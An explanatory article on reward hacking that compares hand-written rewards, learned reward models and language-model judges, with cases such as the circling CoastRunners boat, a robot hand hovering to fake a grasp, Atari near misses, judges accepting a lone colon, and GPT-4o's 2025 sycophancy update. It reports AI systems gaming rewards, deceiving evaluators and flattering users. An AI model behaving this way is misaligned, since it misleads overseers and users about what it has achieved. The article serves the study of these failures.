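# How hand-written rewards, learned reward models and language-model judges are exploited, and whether they fail in different ways

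## Three kinds of grader and two kinds of error

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces some behaviour, a grader gives it a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and control simulated robots, and it is now a standard stage in making language models such as ChatGPT. The algorithm raises the score whatever the score measures, sometimes through behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

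OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that circles a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finishes the race. The fault is visible in the scoring rule, which gives points for hitting targets but not for finishing, and a better rule would have fixed it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used to check answers often marked a lone colon or a single blank space as correct. The judges had sound instructions to accept right answers but failed to apply them.

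### What happens in a training step

The system being trained is called a policy, which is a rule that takes in a situation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy chooses actions at random. After each round, the training algorithm shifts the policy a little towards the actions that brought reward, and after many rounds the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold.

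With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature and the whole response takes the place of the switch. The whole response usually gets a single score. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm, the model writes several responses to one prompt and the grader scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, and the adjusted scores are about +1.7 for the first two and about −0.6 for the other six. The algorithm then makes the first two more probable and the other six less probable.

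That arithmetic is the same whatever the reason a response scored 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including responses it accepts wrongly. Errors do harm when they favour some responses over others. A grader that adds the same bonus to every response does no damage, because the subtraction removes the bonus.

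### From formulas to learned graders

The oldest kind of grader is the hand-written reward, a fixed formula or program that computes the score. The thermostat and the boat each have one. So does a language model whose training program compares its final answer with a reference solution or runs its code against a test suite. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards.

A hand-written reward doesn't work when nobody can express the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to say which function. Yet most people can recognise a clean table. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the general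 assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It makes an exception for outputs that are only a yes or no, which can be as hard to check as to work out.

A person cannot sit and score thousands of hours of a robot's practice, however. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and trained a neural network to predict the choices. This network is a reward model. It assigns each clip a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

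exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, so the network extrapolated nearly all of the reward used in training from that small sample.

The newest kind is the language-model judge, a language model that grades according to written instructions. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and a response and returns yes or no, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its appeal is partly that it is less rigid than fixed rules. A program that compares strings of characters treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and it can't grade answers to open-ended medical questions. For questions like that, developers often give the judge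 a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.

Learned graders are more flexible than formulas but harder to inspect. A reward model consists of millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no one can tell from them which outputs will score well. A judge falls between a formula and a reward model, because people can read its plain-English instructions but can't inspect how it applies them. OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in the post that described the boat, warning that if neural networks supplied the reward, there could be "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

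### Splitting the gap

The boat and the colon went wrong in different places, and a little bookkeeping makes the difference exact. Take any output, and put three numbers on one scale: the value its designers would place on it, the score that their formula, labels or instructions ask for, and the score that the grader gives. Then

score given − value intended = (score asked for − value intended) + (score given − score asked for).

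Specification error is the gap between the score the designer asked for and the value the designer intended, while grader error is the gap between the score the grader gives and the score the designer asked for.

A program runs its formula as written, so its grader error is zero unless it has a bug. Gupta and Joshi cite one such bug, in an answer checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. A learned grader has both kinds of error. For a reward model, the score asked for is the one the human labellers would have given that output. For a judge, it is the score a careful reader would give by applying the instructions as they stand. Both scores are partly hypothetical, and careful readers disagree, so the two errors can be hard to tell apart in practice.

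In an invented example of the split, a company trains a model to tell beginners how to mend a flat bicycle tyre, and a judge is instructed to award two points for each of five steps the answer explains.

| Answer | Value intended | Score asked for | Score given | Specification error | Grader error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains four steps clearly | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains all five, scattered through ten pages on the history of rubber | 4 | 10 | 10 | +6 | 0 |
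| Explains two steps and merely names the other three | 3 | 4 | 10 | +1 | +6 |
| Consists of the sentence "All five steps are explained below" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

The only good answer is also the only one that doesn't get full marks. If the company replaced the judge with a flawless one, the single empty sentence would drop to 0 and the half-finished answer to 4, but the history of rubber would keep its 10 and still beat the good answer. If the company instead kept the judge and added a penalty for padding, the history of rubber would score lower, but the empty sentence would stay on top.

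The two errors can also cancel. A judge with an unexplained bias against long answers might give the history of rubber a 4, which is the right score, because a grader error of −6 offsets a specification error of +6. If a company then switched to a judge that followed the specification more faithfully, it would get worse answers, because less of the specification error would be offset.

Several groups have made much the same distinction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people want, and say that their experiments capture only the first. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two errors separately. They hold the rubric fixed and compare the training judge with stronger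 judges to expose grader error, then compare strong judges with and without the rubric to expose faults in the rubric. The distinction matters in practice because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a better judge fixes only the judge's mistakes. By contrast, the "proxy gap" in Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is the sum of both errors with its sign reversed, so it can show that something went wrong but not what to fix.

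### Optimizing a score too far

An error in a grader is harmless until optimization favors outputs that exploit it. To see when that happens, researchers compare the proxy reward, which the policy trains on, with the gold reward, a more trusted score used only to check whether the policy improved. Overoptimization is training past the point where the gold reward stops rising with the proxy reward.

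A "gold" reward is more trusted than the grader being tested, but it can still be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three leading language models, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth. Often there is no gold reward. Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, argues that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far the grader is from the true objective, so no one can tell whether a rising reward reflects improvement or hacking. He therefore built an artificial task in which a model cites reasons for access-control decisions and a program computes their faithfulness exactly. When trained against one lenient grader, the model learned to pad its answers. Its proxy score finished at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667, on a small test of 96 episodes.

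The usual measure of how hard a policy has been optimized is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained policy and averages their log probability under the trained policy minus their log probability under the starting model. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. If the starting model would write some response once in a thousand tries and the trained policy writes it every time, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy close to the starting model.

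Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a grader without changing the model. The model writes n responses, the grader scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used. The KL divergence is given by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model at each step and builds on that change in the next, so it can reach responses that the starting model would almost never write. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for both optimization and overoptimization, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Both can overoptimize, so a grader's errors can surface even without training the model further if n is large enough.

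The general principle is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs into a range where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers are better up to a page but worse at ten. Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher alters recorded marks, which does not improve what students have learned. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent who manipulates the measure for its own goals, as people in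 colonial India did, in a possibly legendary story, when they bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The variants often occur together, but they predict different things. In the simplest regressional case, where noise and true quality have equal variance, true quality rises half as much as the score, so optimizing harder still helps. Gao and colleagues point out that under this model the gold reward should never fall as the proxy rises. When it does fall, either the noise doesn't fit the model's assumptions or another variant is involved. They reserve the adversarial variant for a policy that actively manipulates its grader, which they thought their own 2022 models were too weak to do.

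When the score rises but quality falls, we therefore still need to know whether the error lay in what the designers asked for or in how the grader applied it. We also need to know whether someone who read the reward beforehand could have foreseen the problem, as a reader of the boat's scoring rule might have. A full diagnosis also explains how optimization found the error, since training can only reinforce a trick that the policy stumbles on at least occasionally, and how people noticed the problem when the training score looked excellent throughout. Their response, such as rewriting a formula, collecting more labels, retraining a judge or stopping training sooner, is also evidence about which of the two errors they had.

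## A boat race and a block: rewards written by hand

The boat that circled the lagoon was in CoastRunners, a video game in which most people try to finish a race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. In 2016 OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

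The lagoon held three targets, and the trained policy timed its circles to hit each one just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. Circling also earned more points than a boat could get by completing the course normally, so the training algorithm had worked.

### When circling beats finishing

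Whether a reward for finishing would fix this depends on its size and on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A point earned t steps from now counts as γᵗ points today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing takes 60 seconds, earns 500 points and ends the race. Circling earns 1 point every second, starting now and continuing forever. Finishing is then worth 500 × γ⁶⁰, and circling is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

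| Discount factor per second | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | Circling |
| 0.95 | 23 | 20 | Finishing |
| 0.99 | 274 | 100 | Finishing |
| 0.999 | 471 | 1,000 | Circling |

Finishing earns a higher return than circling only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.947 and 0.998. Below that range, the prize is too far off to count for much, and above it, the single points from circling add up to more than the prize. If the prize is smaller than about 164 points, circling earns more at every discount factor. A designer could therefore tune the prize until the boat finished the race, then make it circle again by changing γ, which is unrelated to the race itself. OpenAI's post doesn't mention a prize for finishing.

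### Hints that leave the best policy alone

If the only reward comes at the finish, an untrained policy may never reach it. Designers address this with reward shaping, which gives extra reward for steps in the right direction. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals in the 1930s. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by first rewarding it for going into the closet.

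Shaping often goes wrong in the way the boat did. Parr describes a robot footballer that earns reward for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical version of the cyclist's problem. Every step loses 1 point, each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each pair of steps gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent can earn more than the goal's 100 points by moving back and forth for long enough.

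Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might stand for how close that situation is to the goal. Moving from s to a new situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Progress earns a bonus, and undoing the progress costs it again. To see why this cannot change which policy is best, add up the bonuses for the first two steps, discounting the second by γ:

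[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle situation cancels, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that the first term vanishes over an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting situation, so the hints shift every policy's total by the same amount without changing their ranking. In Klassen's example, if the potentials rise by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses 4 points instead of 1. Shuttling then loses 2 points per pair of steps, the same as with no hints.

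The points in CoastRunners fail this test. Potential-based hints must add up to the same total on every endless route from the same start, but a boat that circles in the lagoon collects points forever, while one that idles at the starting line collects none. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) identifies the same flaw in a toy version, where a boat on a small grid earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile for the full 100 steps earns as much as sailing laps.

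Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the one the designer is using. Jenner and colleagues later showed that the result holds even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible.

Under the theorem, shaping preserves a goal only if the reward already includes it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the boat's targets as badly designed shaping, which explains the circling. But if OpenAI had only replaced the target points with potential-based hints, every policy would have scored the same, because the score included no reward for finishing. The boat needed a reward for finishing as well as hints that didn't conflict with it.

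### The upside-down brick

Expressing the final goal as a formula can also be hard. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the arm got a reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate stages. In the published version, the arm gets 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

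As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, one of the formulas Popov and colleagues tried along the way rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. When a brick sits on top of another, its bottom face is about one brick's height off the table. The same is true of a brick lying upside down on the table, which is much easier to arrange, so the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues mention the episode in half a sentence and attribute it to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

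Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller formula would have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue brick. The first condition rules out the flip, and the second rules out raising the brick somewhere else. Nobody would think to say either of these to a person. The published formula counts a brick as grasped when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick can be that high. That assumption is sound only if flipping the brick can't lift the point used to measure its height.

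With another draft reward, the arm never stacked the bricks, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. As in the lagoon, a steady reward competed with a larger one that came later. Popov and colleagues also found that the arm could learn from the stacking reward alone, without intermediate rewards, if they started practice runs partway through successful attempts, so that it often began close to a finished stack.

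### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

The boat and the brick are anecdotes, and nobody can tell from them how often a flawed formula does harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, therefore built flawed rewards on purpose. For each task they wrote down a true reward, which served as the gold reward, and trained policies on a proxy that differed from it in a known way. They used four simulators:

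- a road network, where the policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers;
- a COVID epidemic, where the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing;
- a patient with type 1 diabetes, to whom the policy gives insulin;
- the Atari game Riverraid, where the policy flies a plane along a river.

They sorted their nine proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different measure for the same goal, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the relevant area, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and pushes congestion onto side streets.

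| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
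| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Four of the nine flaws did no harm in this test. One of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that measuring the wrong thing is more dangerous than giving the right things the wrong weights.

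Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters in the policy's neural network, by two to four orders of magnitude. In four cases the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size, which they call a phase transition. The clearest case is the one that rewards average speed. A car controlled by the policy waits on a ramp to join a busy highway. With small policies the car merges, which slows the other traffic slightly. With larger ones it stops on the ramp and stays there. Suppose, with invented figures, that nineteen cars are driving at 30 metres per second and merging would slow all twenty to 27. With the twentieth car parked, the average is 28.5, so parking earns a higher reward even though the people in that car never get home.

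Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. When the team let the traffic policy control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More frequent testing in the epidemic, which gave the policy better information, also tended to lower the true reward a little. In Riverraid, the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but it did harm with longer training, after an early period in which both rewards rose.

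How bad these results look depends partly on which true reward the researchers chose. Hardly anyone would defend the parked car, but the glucose simulator is a less clear case. There, the larger policies gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was expected cost, with a hospital visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, but many patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk.

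Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward would have given little protection. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tests, often a strong one, including in cases where training on the proxy did harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reused the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and measured the correlation under an ordinary policy before optimization. Every proxy was correlated with the true reward, but optimizing it still led to reward hacking. Training moved the policy out of the range where the correlation held, which is known as extremal Goodhart.

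Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had already approved. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time on a highway bottleneck, but only 45.2% of the time in the epidemic, where random guessing would score 50%. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

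### How far reading the formula helps

As with the boat, the flaws in the later cases are easy to see once someone points them out. The brick's reward refers to the wrong face, and a stranded car counts in the average speed as just one slow car among many. Such a flaw also stays the same however capable the policy is. Pan and colleagues trained their largest and smallest traffic policies on the same formula, and only the policies' ability to exploit it changed. Once designers find a loophole, they can permanently close that loophole by rewriting the formula.

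The flaw is harder to see in advance. OpenAI's researchers knew how CoastRunners awarded points and still expected the boat to race. Someone who read the scoring rule could have noticed that it left out the finish, but would also have needed a map to learn that three targets in a lagoon reappear fast enough for a boat to keep scoring all game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, warns about hindsight bias, the habit of overestimating how predictable a result was.

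The same collection shows that a rewritten formula can have a new loophole. The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, using an algorithm that breeds new designs from the highest-scoring ones. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high they raised the block that had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he found long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. The second formula had much the same fault as the Lego reward, since it measured the height of one part of the body without requiring the body to stay upright.

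Even when a reward formula is fine, a policy can exploit bugs in the simulator, which a careful reading of the formula would not reveal. Pan and colleagues rewarded their Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so the plane survived without shooting. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

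In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) also used an evolutionary algorithm, with the game's score as the reward, and came across a bug in the arcade game Q*bert. Their best policy averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, while policies from two other runs of the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best policy failed to trigger the bug in 22 of the 30 games and scored low in those, so it must have averaged over 900,000 points in the other eight. Because they were testing a search method, they list the discovery among their contributions.

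The frozen plane is a specification error rather than a grader error, because the formula correctly scored a flight that nobody wanted. Q*bert is harder to classify. The game also awards the points, so if the fault is in its scoring code, it is a grader error. Krakovna and colleagues describe such cases more usefully as false assumptions about how the simulated world works, which usually go unstated because they never occurred to the designer. The natural repair is to fix the simulator. A designer could instead add a rule that the plane must keep moving, but only after someone had noticed the bug, and the rule would not address the next bug.

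## Rewards learned from people: Atari agents and a 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips after a person compared about 900 pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was much less elegant.

A reward learned from people's comparisons of clips can go wrong because people pick the wrong clip or because the reward model generalizes incorrectly from correct choices. Early experiments with robots and Atari games produced both failures.

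### What one comparison teaches

To score a clip, the reward model gives each moment a number and adds the numbers up. The formula given earlier, which turns the scores of two clips into the chance that a person prefers one of them, is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It depends only on the difference between the scores. Training minimizes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the person's choice:

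loss = −ln P(the chosen clip beats the other).

Suppose the model gives clip A a score of 1 and clip B a score of 2, and the person picks A. These scores imply a 27% chance of that choice, so the loss is 1.31. If the person had picked B, the loss would have been 0.31. To reduce the loss, training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to the probability the model assigned to B, which is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If each score moves by half that amount, A rises to 1.37 and B falls to 1.63. The predicted chance of A is then 43%, and the loss is 0.84. If the person judges the clips to be tied, the loss is lowest when their scores are equal.

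In real training, a label on one pair of clips changes the network's parameters, which determine the score of every clip, so it also shifts the scores of clips that nobody compared. This lets a few thousand labels cover a whole game, but it can also lead the model to reward something no labeller ever saw.

Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted chance from P to 0.9P + 0.05. A single wrong click on a pair that the model scores ten points apart would otherwise produce a loss of 10. The adjustment caps the loss at about 3, so one mistake distorts the model less.

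A comparison also doesn't record how much better one clip is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that two clips with rewards of 10 and 11 get the same label as two with rewards of 10 and 100. The model can learn the size of the gap only if it is also trained on comparisons involving rewards in between.

### A hand in front of the camera

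OpenAI's 2017 post also describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object (a ball in the post's animation). A person judged its attempts on video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Appearing to grasp the ball is easier than grasping it. In a flat image, a hand anywhere on the line from the camera to the ball covers the ball. To grasp it, the hand must also be at the right distance and close its fingers. A policy trying random movements will cover the ball sooner than it will grasp it, and once people preferred clips of the hand covering the ball, training made that behavior more common. The policy can learn this without knowing that an evaluator exists, although the post describes such policies as tricking the evaluators.

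The reward model may not have made any mistake here. If people thought they saw a grasp, a model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have given the hovering hand a high score. The labels favored the wrong behavior, which makes this a specification error. The team's repair, adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, fits that diagnosis. The published record is only a few sentences and an animation, with no indication of how often the hand did this.

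Ibarz and colleagues found more wrong labels when they hired contractors to compare clips of Atari games. They told the contractors to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip, but some of the resulting preferences conflicted with the game's score:

- In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. It was then sometimes worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.
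- In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a booby-trapped temple, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive.

Labellers also preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They may have meant this as encouragement, but these preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless movements.

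The reward model learns a consistent preference, such as the one for hitting the ball, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the team added random mistakes at that rate to otherwise perfect labels, performance fell little in most games, with the exception of Montezuma's Revenge.

### Near misses in Atari

Studying the reward model's own mistakes requires correct labels. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues therefore replaced the human labeller with a program that picked whichever clip had the higher game score. They trained policies on nine games, starting from recordings of an expert player. They withheld the score from the policy and used it as the gold reward.

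They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Although the new policy had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the learned reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

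*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such incidents, describes how the policies behaved. In Hero, the policy fired shots that looked as if they would hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab a key but didn't grab it. In Private Eye, a detective game, it seemed about to catch a suspect but never caught one.

All three are near misses, and the training method helps explain why. Each label covers a whole clip of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, so it doesn't show which step earned the points. If the character reaches for the key and gets it in nearly every labelled clip, a model that gives the reward slightly too early fits the labels almost as well as one that gives it only when the character gets the key. Only clips that end between the reach and the grab would distinguish the two models. Ibarz and colleagues found that their models matched the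 true score less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and they attribute the exploitation to this imprecise timing.

The error hardly matters if the policy then takes the key. But a policy that keeps reaching for the key and stopping short can collect the reward each time, much as the simulated cyclist earned points for riding towards its goal and lost none for riding away. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the cyclist's reward themselves, whereas nobody wrote a reward for nearly grabbing a key, and the labels didn't justify one. The fault in the three Atari games is therefore a grader error.

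Perfect labels didn't remove every specification error. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the team replaced the end of each game with a small penalty that the policy had to learn. The submarine never learned to surface for air, because the extra time shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty. The team had chosen the penalty, so a more accurate reward model would not have changed it.

### Labels that keep arriving

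Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. In their normal procedure, they kept sampling clips from the policy's latest play, labelling them and retraining the reward model. Once near misses became common, they would appear in the sample and be ranked below clips in which the character got the key, so the retrained model would reward them less.

Fresh labels repair exploits only after they appear. Even with them, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Leike and colleagues note that feedback on a policy's own behaviour is only reactive, which is fine in a video game but not for a robot that could injure someone on its first attempt.

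An earlier experiment by Christiano and colleagues is also evidence for this. When they collected all the labels for Pong at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained policy loses most points, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing from the early clips and little about winning.

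In the fullest version of the Atari experiment, the program labelled 500 pairs at the start and 6,300 more during training. A person would need about nine hours to label that many at 750 an hour, the rate that Ibarz and colleagues use. Most of the labels came early, and near the end of training the program was labelling pairs at about a tenth of the initial rate.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. This slightly overstates their evidence, because in most runs a program that never misjudged a clip stood in for the human. New labels correct a reward model that has generalized badly, but only if the labels are right. More labels based on the same camera view would still have rewarded the hovering hand, and more labels from someone who likes to see the ball hit would not have taught the Pong policy to score.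 Krakovna and colleagues likewise list faulty human feedback and poor generalization as separate causes of a bad reward model.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

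| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to users |
| 27 April | Decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed the standing instructions it receives |
| 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published a first explanation |
| 2 May | Published a longer account of the training and testing |

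OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

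OpenAI hasn't published the signals' weights or the formula that combines them. This invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect if the total is a weighted average. A user asks about a flawed business plan, and each signal scores two possible responses out of 10.

| Response | Primary signal | User-rating signal | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
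|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The primary signal scores the honest response higher, but once its weight falls below two-thirds, training favours praise, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

The user-rating signal was almost certainly learned. A response newly written in training has no ratings yet, so something has to predict them, and Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, takes this to be a reward model. But people chose to include the signal and decided how much weight to give it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams, looking for the cause, found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

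The predictions may have been accurate. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. A flawless predictor of their ratings might have favoured the new version too, so the incident looks more like the hovering hand than the near misses in Atari. A user who rates one pleasant answer can't see what months of such answers will do, just as the person watching the hand couldn't see depth. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

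The other tests also missed the problem or failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that staff set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

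After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

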